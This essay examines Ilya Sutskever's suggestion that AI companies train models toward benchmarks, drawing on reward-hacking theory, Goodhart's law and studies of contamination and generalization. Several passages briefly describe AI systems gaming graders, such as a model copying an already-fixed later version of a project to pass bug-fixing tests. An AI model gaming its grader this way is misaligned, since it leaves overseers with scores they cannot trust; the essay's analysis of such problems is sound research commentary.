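# Sutskever's warning that AI researchers train to the benchmarks

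## What Sutskever said and the background to it

In November 2025 the computer scientist Ilya Sutskever suggested that AI companies, without quite meaning to, train their models toward the tests used to compare them. If what a model learns this way carries over badly to other work, the model will score very well and still disappoint its users. Sutskever offered this as a possible explanation for something that puzzled him, and he presented no data.

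Sutskever is one of the best-known researchers in the field. In 2012, at the University of Toronto, he built AlexNet with Alex Krizhevsky and their doctoral supervisor Geoffrey Hinton. The success of this image-recognition program helped to turn AI research toward large neural networks. He later co-founded OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and was its chief scientist until he left in May 2024. A month later he started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The chipmaker NVIDIA (2026), an investor in SSI, credits him with leading the research behind OpenAI's o1, an early "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before it answers. o1 came out of the kind of training that Sutskever later worried about.

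He made the suggestion in the first five minutes of a long interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever* (2025) on 25 November.

### Benchmarks, pre-training and reinforcement learning

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It might consist of several hundred bugs from real software projects, and a model's score would be the share it fixes. Researchers use benchmarks to measure progress, and companies publish the scores when they release a model, so a good deal of reputation and money depends on them. Sutskever and Patel call benchmarks "evals", short for evaluations.

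Companies train a language model in stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, piece by piece. Sutskever described this text as "the whole world as projected by people onto text". He thinks pre-training has two strengths, the amount of text and the fact that nobody has to think hard about what to include.

Reinforcement learning (RL) comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the behavior that scored well more likely. In a bug-fixing task, for example, the model might receive a small program that gives the wrong number of days for February in leap years, along with a user's complaint about it. It can open files, change lines and run the program. It reads the complaint, finds the faulty function, rewrites the condition that identifies leap years, and stops. The grader, in this case a program that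 runs a set of tests, then gives the attempt 1 point if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

The last step is to update the model. In one common scheme, the model attempts the same task several times, and the training program compares each score with the average. If three of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.375, so each passing attempt scores 0.625 above it and each failing attempt 0.375 below. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the steps of passing attempts more likely in similar situations and the steps of failing attempts less likely, each in proportion to the attempt's distance from the average. It repeats this process over a great many tasks.

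Sutskever gave Patel much the same account. The model may take thousands of actions before it produces a solution, and in the simplest form of RL it learns nothing until that solution is graded. The single grade is then the training signal for every action, so a clumsy step in a passing attempt is reinforced as much as a clever one. Anything the grader does not check, such as whether another programmer could read the fix, has no direct effect on the update.

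The buggy program, the complaint, the tests and the actions available to the model make up an RL environment. People have to build it and decide that it should be about leap years rather than, for instance, talking a confused customer through a refund.

### The puzzle and two explanations

Patel had remarked that the models seemed smarter than their economic impact would imply. Sutskever agreed that this was very confusing, since the models do well on evals he considers hard but their economic impact "seems to be dramatically behind". He gave an example from "vibe coding", which means programming by telling a model in ordinary language what one wants. A user asks the model to fix a bug. The model agrees effusively, but its fix introduces a second bug. When the user points this out, the model apologises just as effusively, and its next fix brings back the first bug. The two bugs can keep alternating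 in this way. Sutskever asked, "How is that possible?" and said he was not sure.

The small economic effect and the loop between two bugs may have different causes. The economic effect could be small for reasons unrelated to training, since firms take time to buy new tools and longer to reorganise around them. Sutskever had just said that AI would spread through the economy and that people would feel its impact strongly. The loop is a failure of the model itself, one a novice programmer would notice, and it would persist even if every firm adopted the model. That makes it the better clue that something is wrong with how models learn, although it is one anecdote and Sutskever did not say how often such loops occur.

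Sutskever offered two explanations. The one he called "more whimsical" was that RL might make models "a little too single-minded and narrowly focused", so that they fail at basic things because they are less aware in some ways, even though RL makes them more aware in others. He spent only a couple of sentences on this. If this were right, the problem would lie in RL itself, and choosing better tasks might not help much.

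The other explanation is about that choice. Sutskever said that it was easy to decide what data to use in pre-training, because the answer was everything. RL has no such default. People must decide which kinds of training they want for which purposes, and they could build an enormous variety of environments. (Companies do filter and weight their pre-training text, so the contrast is one of degree.) "From what I hear," he said, all the companies have teams that produce new environments and add them to the training. Later in the interview he said that companies' models are much alike after pre-training, because the data are much the same, and start to diverge when different people devise different RL training. He also said, citing only talk on Twitter, that companies now use more computing power on RL than on pre-training. If so, the choice of environments has a large effect on the resulting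 model.

When people choose RL environments, Sutskever suggested, they "take inspiration from the evals". He imagined a researcher who wants the model's evals to look great at release and asks what RL training could help with that. This could happen even without much vanity, because a benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, and an environment needs tasks with a grader. Someone who has studied a benchmark therefore already has most of the design for an environment.

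Suppose a well-known benchmark contains five hundred bugs from popular open-source projects. A team that wants a better score could collect ten thousand bugs from other projects, put them in the same format, and grade the fixes with the same sort of tests. These new tasks would make up a benchmark-inspired environment. The training data need not include any of the benchmark's own questions or answers. Including them would be contamination, a cruder problem that Sutskever did not allege.

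He said that people do this "inadvertently", which seems slightly at odds with his imagined researcher, who knows what the scores are for. He probably meant that researchers deliberately pursue good scores but don't intend to make the benchmark a worse guide to the model. They want to improve the model, and they treat higher benchmark scores as improvement.

Sutskever then said that this habit, combined with models' inadequate generalization, "has the potential to explain a lot of what we are seeing". Generalization here means how far training on some tasks improves performance on different ones. He conceded that "we don't today even understand" the disconnect between eval performance and real-world performance, or what that phrase means.

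Patel then said he liked the idea that "the real reward hacking is the human researchers" who focus too much on the evals. Reward hacking means raising a score without improving what the score was meant to measure, and researchers usually apply the term to models. Sutskever neither adopted the phrase nor objected to it. Patel suggested two remedies, a wider range of environments or a way of learning that carries over from one environment to another, and Sutskever replied with an analogy.

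### The two students

Sutskever described two students of competitive programming, in which contestants solve short algorithmic puzzles against the clock. One decides to become the best and practises for 10,000 hours, solving every problem, memorising the proof techniques and learning to write the standard algorithms quickly and without errors. This student becomes one of the best. The other thinks competitive programming is cool, practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does really well. Sutskever asked which student would have the better career, and Patel said the one who practised for 100 hours.

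Sutskever agreed, and said that models are like the student with 10,000 hours, "but even more". He said developers gather every competitive programming problem, generate variations, and train on them all. The result is a great competitive programmer that can readily use every algorithm, but he thought one should not expect skill that comes from so much preparation to extend to other things.

The analogy illustrates well how the same score can mean different things depending on how someone achieved it. A strong contest result after 100 hours of practice is evidence of general talent, since there was hardly time for anything else to produce it. After 10,000 hours, the result is mostly evidence of the practice, so it is a poorer basis for predicting the student's career, even if the practice did no harm. In the "whimsical" explanation, by contrast, RL actively makes the model worse at something.

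The student comparison is less good at explaining where general talent comes from. When Patel asked what the 100-hour student had been doing beforehand, Sutskever said that such people have the "it" factor, and that he had known one as an undergraduate, but he didn't explain what "it" is. The comparison also depends on limited time, which constrains students more than companies. Someone who spends 10,000 hours on contests has less time to learn other parts of programming, whereas a company with enough computing power can train a model on contests and many other things as well. Patel also wondered whether pre-training is a kind of 10,000 hours of practice, which the model gets without extra training because the material is already in the text. Sutskever answered that it is very hard to reason about how models rely on their pre-training data, and that he did not think pre-training had a human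 counterpart.

### The argument in steps

Sutskever was talking, not writing a proof, but his reasoning comes apart into four claims:

1. Teams at AI companies build RL environments with benchmarks in mind.
2. What a model learns in those environments generalizes poorly to other work.
3. Benchmark scores therefore run ahead of the model's usefulness.
4. This explains much of the gap that people see in practice between scores and results.

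Scores mislead only when both claims hold. If practice on benchmark-like bugs made a model better at programming in general, taking inspiration from the evals (claim 1) would be a sensible way to train, and the model's usefulness would rise along with its scores. Poor generalization (claim 2) would be a real weakness on its own, but benchmarks chosen without regard to the training would tend to expose it.

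Sutskever's support for the claims is uneven. For claim 1 he had hearsay and a guess about motives. He had been out of OpenAI for eighteen months, and "from what I hear" covers only the existence of the environment-building teams; he said he thinks they look to the evals. For claim 2 he relied on a broader conviction, which he called "super obvious", that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". That may well be true, but the argument depends on how much practising on benchmark-like bugs helps a model with ordinary programming work, and a comparison with people does not settle that. A model could be far worse than people at carrying lessons from one field to another and still benefit substantially from such practice.

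Claim 3 follows if the first two hold and if the work people want done differs enough from the benchmark's tasks. Claim 4 also requires that a gap exists, that it is large, and that slow adoption or badly chosen benchmarks do not explain most of it. Sutskever said only that the habit "could explain a lot of what's going on". Claim 4 is the weakest of the four as he stated it, because he gave no way to tell how much of the gap each possible cause explains.

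### Where Sutskever stood

Sutskever had a stake in the matter through his company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI). At the time of the interview, SSI had raised $3 billion. Companies like OpenAI spend $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, according to public estimates Patel cited. SSI planned to focus on research and sell nothing for the time being. On its website, the company promises "one goal and one product", with no distraction from product cycles and with its work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". Sutskever told Patel that companies in the market have to take part in a "rat race" that forces difficult trade-offs on them. Asked what set SSI apart, he named its technical approach, which he connected with ideas about understanding generalization.

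Sutskever's explanation of the industry's trouble was also an argument for his own company. If current models fail because they generalize badly, and because competition pushes their makers toward scores that look good, investors should want a laboratory that studies generalization and stays out of the competition. A critic can fairly say that he was promoting his own bet and would not disclose the ideas behind it.

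The criticism has some force against claim 1, because listeners mostly have to take his word for what happens inside other companies. It has much less force against claim 2, which anyone with a model and enough computing power can test. It is also unclear whether running SSI shaped Sutskever's view that the usual approach is missing something, or whether that view led him to start the company. He had also turned down an offer from Meta to buy SSI, which suggests that he believes in its approach, though he could still be wrong. The companies on the other side also have an interest, since they use high scores to sell their models.

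Sutskever described SSI as an attempt to find out whether some promising ideas really were promising, and he said it might drop its plan to release nothing until it had built superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). In the interview he predicted that the current approach would go some distance and then "peter out". Three days after the interview was published, as The Decoder (2025) reported, he clarified on X that scaling up current methods would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing. His complaint about benchmarks is compatible with rapid progress, because scores can overstate a model's usefulness even while that usefulness grows.

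In July 2026 NVIDIA announced an investment in SSI and a supply of chips that would increase the company's computing power about tenfold. Sutskever said that SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up". By then SSI had raised more than $7 billion but had not released any notable models or research papers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). Outsiders could not yet compare its training method with the one he criticized. In the interview, he cited human learning as proof that a better way of learning is possible.

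## How researchers, rather than models, can reward-hack

Patel called the human researchers the real reward hackers, using a term that computer scientists had developed for programs. The term has an exact definition, so we can check whether his remark is literally true.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) distinguish the true objective, which is what someone wants, from a proxy, the score that stands in for it. The proxy is hackable if switching from one policy (a rule for how to act) to another can raise the expected proxy score while lowering the expected score on the true objective.

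Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen but rewards it only for cleaning the attic. The robot scores 1 for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms. This proxy is hackable because a higher score can mean fewer clean rooms. But an incomplete measure isn't always hackable. If the owner rewards the robot for the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, a higher score never means fewer clean rooms.

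Such safe proxies are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every random mixture of behaviors counts as a possible policy, a proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies in the same order as the true objective, or one of the two gives every policy the same score. Almost any benchmark is hackable in this sense, so calling one hackable is a weak criticism. A stronger criticism has to claim that AI companies actually make the harmful kind of change.

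For a company, the policy is its choice of training tasks, the proxy is the set of scores it publishes on launch day, and the true objective is the model's usefulness. The company reward-hacks if it switches to tasks that raise the scores but make the model less useful. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a rival definition, in which reward hacking occurs when the true reward falls below that of a chosen base policy, so the result depends on the base. If the base is last year's training, hardly any company reward-hacks, since new models are generally more useful than old ones. If the base is the same budget spent on a wider range of tasks, a company can reward-hack even while its models improve every year. Patel's remark is much more plausible on the second comparison.

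Sutskever thought researchers did this inadvertently. Neither definition requires intent, so the term fits researchers who mean well, even though "hacking" sounds deliberate. Skalse and colleagues open with the examples of a boat in a racing game that circles to collect "powerups" instead of following the course, and of universities that reject their best applicants to look more selective. The boat does not know it is cheating. The term is still a poor basis for blaming researchers, because blame would depend on an ability the boat lacks, which is to notice that the score no longer reflects the goal and to measure something else.

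### Goodhart's law on launch day

The general principle is Goodhart's law, which *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) quotes in its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart originally made a narrower point about monetary policy in 1975, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when someone uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four ways this can happen, and which one applies to AI companies depends on who is relying on the scores.

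A company that uses benchmark scores to steer its own research is a case of the causal variant, in which acting on a measure changes what the measure depends on. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher whose students take two tests with correlated results. If the teacher trains test-taking skills, the correlation is likely to fall, because the training has changed one of the causes of doing well on both tests. They add that the students need not end up worse off. Similarly, practice on benchmark-like bugs raises a model's score by making it familiar with that sort of bug, and the score becomes a weaker measure of how the model handles anything else. The company misleads itself, which fits Sutskever's "inadvertently".

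Customers and investors rely on the scores too. For them the relevant variant is the adversarial one, specifically the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras until people began to breed them. Tying an incentive to a measure leads people to produce whatever is measured. In a summer 2025 Interconnects podcast, *Interviewing Ross Taylor on the state of AI*, host Nathan Lambert described the incentive at a launch. He said AI companies are constantly raising money, and if bad release numbers scare one investor, the chief executive has a lot of calls to make.

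His guest Ross Taylor, who co-founded the benchmark-tracking site Papers with Code and worked on language models at Meta, called the headline scores published on a model's release day "mostly bullshit". Taylor put more trust in the odd homemade tests that people post the next day, which developers have probably not optimized for, and most of all in using the model for a week or two. If buyers behave as he does, a flattering score helps a developer only briefly. Lambert credited Anthropic's Claude 4 with ending the pursuit of benchmark scores, because users liked it despite its unimpressive results. That was premature for the industry as a whole, and a few minutes later the two agreed that Chinese developers were probably still optimizing for benchmarks more than their American rivals. But the example shows that a company can release a model with unimpressive scores and still do well with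 users.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a team has 100 units of effort to spend on training tasks. Each unit spent on benchmark-like tasks adds 0.5 points to the benchmark score and 0.1 points to performance on other work. Each unit spent on varied tasks adds 0.2 points to both.

| How the team spends its 100 units | Benchmark | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark-like tasks, weak generalization (0.1) | 50 | 10 |
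| Varied tasks | 20 | 20 |
| Benchmark-like tasks, stronger generalization (0.3) | 50 | 30 |

When generalization is weak, moving ten units from varied to benchmark-like tasks raises the benchmark score by 3 points and lowers the score on other work by 1. A team that looks only at the benchmark will move all 100 units. If other work is the true objective, this is reward hacking by Skalse and colleagues' definition, since the proxy ends up 30 points higher and the objective 10 points lower than if every unit had stayed on varied tasks. The model still improves at other work, from 0 to 10, so nobody who compares it with its predecessor will see any harm.

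If the 0.1 were 0.3 instead, the same team, with the same motive, would make the same choice, and benchmark-like training would be better for both the benchmark and other work. The break-even point is 0.2, where a unit of benchmark-like practice helps other work exactly as much as a unit of varied practice does. Whether the researchers are reward hackers therefore depends on how well the training generalizes. Finding that out requires measuring the other work, because the researchers' motive and the benchmark score of 50 are the same in both cases.

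The example assumes that each unit of practice is as useful as the one before. A model probably learns less from the ten-thousandth bug than from the hundredth, and a sensible team would mix the two kinds of task. The example also ignores the possibility that practice on the benchmark makes a model worse at other things in absolute terms, as in Sutskever's "whimsical" explanation. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* shows mathematically how a strong form of the law could arise, in which a higher score goes with a lower value of the goal. This can happen among the very highest scores if the gap between measure and goal is usually small but occasionally enormous. If the gap is normally distributed, the effect is very weak. Sutskever's argument does not depend on the strong form, because it requires only that the effort would have done more good elsewhere.

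### Other ways to get a misleading score

A model can score too well on a benchmark for several reasons, only some of which involve the choice of training tasks. The most familiar is contamination, the leakage of actual test items into the training data. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) explicitly distinguishes contamination from training on related tasks.

Companies and academics check training data for contamination by test problems, but these checks aren't designed to detect training to the benchmarks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a fairly thorough check, which compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. The researchers searched for identical passages, near-duplicates and overlaps in meaning, because reused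 or closely paraphrased problems make it hard to tell skill from memory. A new command-line task with a different goal should pass such a check however closely it imitates the benchmark's format and grader. A developer can therefore truthfully report that its training data are uncontaminated and still have done what Sutskever described.

Researchers can also raise a score by choosing which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and where a few companies could test many private variants and publish only the best. In the paper's simulation, a company that tested 20 variants gained about 50 points on the site's rating scale. This kind of gain doesn't require training toward the benchmark. Manheim and Garrabrant call the underlying effect regressional, meaning that picking the top score partly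 selects for luck.

Repeated testing lets chance affect scores more gradually. Suppose a team tries fifty changes to its training, checks each on the same five hundred bugs, and keeps whatever seems to help. Some of the changes will have raised the score by chance, and the model slowly comes to fit those five hundred bugs. *BAITBENCH* (2026) distinguishes this from contamination because information about the test reaches the model through the evaluator, without any test item having to enter the training data.

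Reward hacking usually means that a model cheats its grader. For example, a model that is supposed to fix a bug may find a later version of the project, in which a programmer has already fixed it, and copy the answer. People who build RL environments told Barber and Denain, in interviews for the research group Epoch AI, that preventing such cheating was their most important test of quality. In the case Sutskever had in mind, the model can solve every practice task without cheating, and any problem lies in which tasks the researchers chose.

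These causes can all contribute to a single score. The essay *AI in 2025* attributes apparent progress to an unknown mixture of real gains in capability, hidden contamination and "benchmaxxing" (slang for pushing up benchmark scores).

### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt published a close predecessor of Sutskever's idea in July 2024, before OpenAI released o1. Their paper, *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, introduced the term "training on the test task" for any use of knowledge about the evaluation tasks during training. They stressed that it was "not a malpractice".

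Researchers tested 56 models that had only been pre-trained on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, which has school-level mathematics problems. Models trained after November 2023 beat older ones that used the same amount of computing power by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on similar questions, and the newer models' advantage disappeared. As a check, they gave the extra training to only some of the older models. This created a similar gap, which also disappeared once all the models had the same preparation.

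Another of their experiments makes contamination an unlikely explanation. On two further benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no advantage when the test checked which answer the model rated as the most probable continuation of the question. A large advantage appeared when the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format, and the advantage on MMLU disappeared when they removed that format. The newer models had mostly become better at answering multiple-choice questions and did not necessarily know more.

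This is good evidence that familiarity with a kind of task can raise scores a great deal without any leaked answers. It is weaker evidence about usefulness, which the study did not measure. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the practice to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which the organizers didn't ban and which became normal. The researchers likewise propose giving every model the same preparation before a test. That makes the comparison between models fairer, but a customer still learns little about whether any of them can do a particular job.

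Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, applied the idea to models trained for mathematics with RL or similar methods. Before testing, they briefly trained every model with RL, first on one solved problem and then on the benchmark's questions without the answers, rewarding whatever answer the model gave most often. Specially trained variants of one fairly small model had outscored the original by about 27 points on average. This lead virtually disappeared after the brief training, although a variant that had learned from a much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, stayed ahead.

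Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the benchmark. But their short training course may itself teach some mathematics, in which case the original model caught up by learning the same thing as its rivals. The improvement extended to questions from the same benchmark that the course had left out, which rules out simple memorization but not this possibility. The models were also far smaller than those that companies launch.

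### When the benchmark looks like the job

Fixing bugs in real software is the hard case for Sutskever's charge, because it is both a well-known kind of benchmark and work that customers pay for. The invented example counted only "other work". Suppose instead that a share w of the work customers want resembles the benchmark, and that each point gained on the benchmark is worth one point on that work. Even with weak generalization, benchmark-like training is then worth 50w + 10(1 − w), against 20 for varied training. The two are equal when w is 0.25, so if more than a quarter of the work resembles the benchmark, training for the score also serves customers better.

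So it matters which features of the benchmark a team copies. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of this kind, a model must repair a software project so that its tests pass. Taylor pointed out that a very large proportion of the problems in SWE-bench come from Django, a toolkit for building websites. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the tests, but some are better engineered than others. Practice at finding and fixing bugs is useful to almost any programmer's employer, while practice at following Django's conventions, or at passing tests with code that no colleague would want to maintain, helps mainly on the benchmark.

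A rough test for reward hacking by researchers is whether the team would still build the environment if the benchmark disappeared. For many bug-fixing tasks, it surely would. A benchmark can inspire such tasks without anyone having reward-hacked, so the first of Sutskever's four claims, that teams build environments with benchmarks in mind, is limited evidence of reward hacking on its own.

### How companies choose their environments

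The closest thing to corroboration of that claim comes from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, posted on 19 December 2025, less than four weeks after Sutskever's interview, Karpathy (2025) wrote that in the typical process of benchmaxxing, teams "inevitably" build training environments next to the areas that benchmarks cover. "Training on the test set is a new art form," he added. He attributed this to the fact that benchmarks almost always come with the automatic grading that RL needs.

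Karpathy's argument makes the practice plausible, but he gives no examples and does not say how he knows. He may also have heard Sutskever's interview, so his account may not be independent. Read strictly, his word "inevitably" describes what happens when teams engage in benchmaxxing, and it leaves open how much of their training is benchmaxxing.

Taylor spoke months before Sutskever, so he was not echoing him. One of the assertions he sent Lambert for the show was that people generally build the wrong kind of environments, "like puzzles, games etc", when they should think about which new capabilities they want. This is only sometimes close to Sutskever's complaint, because a puzzle game can be a bad choice of environment without resembling any benchmark. Taylor also made the remark under the heading of reasoning research and academic blind spots, not in a discussion of what the big companies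 do. His view conflicts with the other half of Sutskever's argument. He thought people had greatly overstated the failure of reasoning models to generalize beyond mathematics and code, since a model that learns to check its work and consider alternatives can use those habits elsewhere.

The most detailed evidence comes from interviews Barber and Denain published in January 2026. They had calls with nine people and got written answers from nine more, who worked at start-ups that sell RL environments, newer AI companies and leading AI companies. Most quoted $200 to $2,000 per task. Contracts often ran to six or seven figures a quarter, and exclusive rights cost four or five times as much as a shared license. One start-up employee guessed that customers asked for environments for RL 10 to 20 times as often as for benchmarking.

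Benchmarks clearly influence some of this market. Barber and Denain's first example of an environment is a set of bug-fixing tasks similar to SWE-bench Verified, and the company Prime Intellect has offered bounties for environments based on prominent benchmarks. One researcher said that the people best at making tasks are probably those whose benchmarks get used. Sellers also cite benchmarks in their advertising. Scale AI reports that open-source models trained in its environments improved on the "corresponding public benchmarks", and offers this as proof that the environments work.

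But the interviews also show buyers moving away from the well-known tests. Coding environments were becoming more like a programmer's workplace, with a code editor and software for tracking tasks. The founders expected rapid growth in environments for office work such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and making spreadsheets. One said that labs care about "what's valuable and what is quantifiable". Another said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but don't transfer as well to other abilities, which would hardly matter to buyers who only wanted a good score in mathematics.

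The word "quantifiable" is still consistent with a milder version of Sutskever's worry, that companies may neglect useful work that is hard to grade. They would then be favoring whatever a grader can check rather than particular benchmarks. The interviews are also limited as evidence, because the sellers have reason to call their products valuable, and several admitted that they don't know exactly what customers do with them. Barber and Denain expected the situation to be quite different within a year.

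The practice is better documented in pre-training, the stage at which Sutskever thought nobody had to choose the data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite the technical reports for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, whose developers chose the mixture of pre-training data through extensive experiments scored on benchmarks. If companies use benchmarks to choose pre-training data, it would be surprising if they ignored them when choosing RL tasks.

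No leading company seems to have given a comparable account of RL itself. When Microsoft AI (2026) introduced its model MAI-Thinking-1, it reported scores of 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro and 97.0% on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest, and wrote that it had developed internal safety benchmarks to guide its progress. Launch reports like this show which scores a company wants people to see. To establish how often companies choose training tasks because of benchmarks, one would need a list of a model's environments and the reason for each, and Barber and Denain note that companies build environments in-house partly to keep their training priorities confidential. Teams probably do take inspiration from the evals, but nobody outside the companies can say whether this accounts for a twentieth of their RL training or half of it.

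## Whether training on benchmark-like tasks improves other work

The result of the worked example depended on how much benchmark-like practice improves other work. Sutskever's second claim is that, for real models, it doesn't help much. But "other work" includes many kinds of tasks, and researchers use "generalize" for at least three different achievements.

Training a model to fix ten thousand bugs may help it fix one it has never seen. Training may also improve a related skill, as when practice on contest puzzles helps a model maintain a large program. Or it may improve the model's judgment, such as its sense of which fix a colleague would be happy to live with or whether a feature is worth building. Sutskever's complaint was about related skills and judgment. He didn't deny that models can solve new contest problems, so showing that a model handles new questions of a familiar kind doesn't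 answer his complaint.

### More environments or a better way to learn

Patel suggested two remedies in response to the puzzle of why superhuman skill at coding contests wouldn't make a model a "more tasteful programmer". One was more varied environments, in which the model would also practise building good applications of many kinds. The other was a better way of learning.

Widening the set of environments can rest on either of two assumptions. The first is that people can list the skills they want and write a grader for each, which leaves out taste wherever nobody knows how to grade it. The second is that enough variety will also improve skills nobody listed. Looking for a better method assumes that one exists and that someone can find it. If someone did, the choice of environments would matter much less, and so would the influence of benchmarks on that choice.

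Sutskever's analogy of the two students favors a better training method over more contest problems, which only add to the 10,000 hours. He also observed that a fifteen-year-old has taken in a tiny fraction of the amount of data used to pre-train a model and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and doesn't make the mistakes models make. This comparison is a good reason to think more efficient learning is possible, although Sutskever allowed that evolution may give people a head start. It gives no reason to think that adding environments has stopped working.

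### Amodei's comparison with pre-training

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, took the opposite view on the same podcast in February 2026, in the episode *We are near the end of the exponential*. Patel had put to him an objection, loosely based on the views of the RL pioneer Richard Sutton, that a system with the core of human learning wouldn't need custom-built environments to learn Excel or a web browser. Amodei's reply did not mention Sutskever by name.

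Amodei called it "a red herring" to say that RL differs from pre-training in this respect. He said pre-training had once been narrow too. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a small body of literary text (he recalled fan fiction), and getting better at predicting that text did not help much with other kinds. Generalization came with GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on a broad collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Amodei remembered giving the model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, a crude statistical regression that it had not been trained on in that exact form. He thinks RL is now broadening in the same way, from mathematics contests to code to many other tasks. He said Anthropic builds RL environments "because we want to generalize", not to cover each skill.

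He granted that efficiency is a puzzle, since models train on trillions of words and people don't, but he guessed that it probably doesn't matter. In his view, training does part of what evolution did for people, and a trained model can then learn quickly from whatever material a user gives it.

Amodei's evidence for this is weaker than the comparison. He said that scores on mathematics contests rise steadily with the logarithm of training time, and that Anthropic sees the same pattern across many kinds of RL tasks. This shows that models improve at what they practise, which nobody disputes. He also said that Anthropic already sees "substantial generalization" from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them, but he gave no figures. He had a little doubt about work like planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. Because Anthropic trains its models this way, Amodei has seen results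 that outsiders haven't, but he also has a commercial interest in the method.

For the comparison to hold, a company's mix of environments would have to resemble the web in the ways that mattered for GPT-2. The web is broad because millions of people wrote it for their own purposes, so OpenAI did not have to think of each topic, as a company must with environments. A model also has the same task with text on any subject, which is to predict what comes next, whereas environments have different rules for what actions are allowed and how the environment responds. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, a 2026 paper, argues that the performance of language agents often collapses when such rules change, and that the problem is not merely a shortage of data within one benchmark. Finally, the web contains a great deal of good judgment even where no one can grade it, and RL environments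 do not.

Amodei's view therefore doesn't support basing RL environments on the evals. If generalization comes from breadth, a team that models its environments only on a few well-known benchmarks is doing RL training that is closer to GPT-1's narrow training than to GPT-2's broader training.

### New questions of the same kind

The clearest experimental result concerns the least disputed kind of generalization, from a benchmark's training questions to its test questions. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used RL to train two copies each of two small open Qwen2.5 models, one copy on the official training questions and the other on the test questions. The copies trained on the test questions scored almost no higher. On MATH, a set of contest problems, the larger model's score rose from 68.8% to 74.0% either way. On HeadQA, a set of healthcare exam questions,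 it rose from 52.2% to 75.2% with the training questions and to 75.6% with the test questions.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a separate set of unseen questions no longer distinguishes good generalization from bad. If practice on similar questions raises scores as much as practice on the test questions themselves, a company can improve its launch-day scores nearly as much as contamination would, without training on the test. A tenth of the MATH training questions was enough to bring the larger model to 73.6%, which suggests that RL mostly brought out skills the model already had.

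The researchers then trained the models on 2,000 very similar problems and tested them on five sets of 80 problems, each less similar in meaning to the training problems than the last. The larger model gained 7.25 points on the nearest set and 5 on the middle one, and lost 2.5 on the farthest. That loss is only two questions out of 80, so I would not rely on it, but the shrinking gain is more convincing because the smaller model showed the same trend. In another test, the researchers replaced a rule of mathematics with a false one, such as a different order of operations, and told the model to follow it. Accuracy was 41.2%, compared with 74.8% on ordinary problems. This can't show that RL caused the lower accuracy, because the comparison doesn't include the untrained model.

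Some models' gains have not carried over even to new questions of the same kind. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (April 2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues retested small open models on AIME, an American mathematics contest, averaging ten runs for each. RL had raised one model, Oat-Zero, from 20.7% to 28.0% on the 2024 contest, but only from 8.7% to 8.8% on the 2025 contest. Another, LIMR, gained ten points on the 2024 contest and lost about one on the 2025 contest. Hochlehnert and colleagues call this overfitting, meaning that training had fitted the models too closely to the older questions.

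The pattern had exceptions. The model DeepScaleR gained eight points on both contests, and Oat-Zero itself improved by about 15 points on two larger sets of mathematics problems, so its gains were not limited to one contest. The 2024 contest has only 30 questions, so each is worth more than three points. These results describe small models and the RL methods of early 2025, and they became dated quickly. A year later, Microsoft AI achieved a near-perfect score on the 2025 contest.

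### From one environment to another

Experiments on neighbouring skills usually train a model in one environment and test it in others. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) did this with five environments. The table gives the results in percentage points for the larger model, which has 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights).

| Environment used for training | Gain in that environment | Average gain in the other four |
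|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine) | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft (making items in a game) | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI (moving around a grid) | +21.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the model gained about 41 points on the tasks it had trained on and 3.4 points on others, roughly a twelfth as much, which is consistent with Sutskever's argument. The effect on other tasks varied widely, however. Training on search questions raised the shopping score from 28.6% to 47.1%, because the model had learned to write better queries and pick out the relevant facts. Training in BabyAI cut the shopping score to 10.3%. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on the list.

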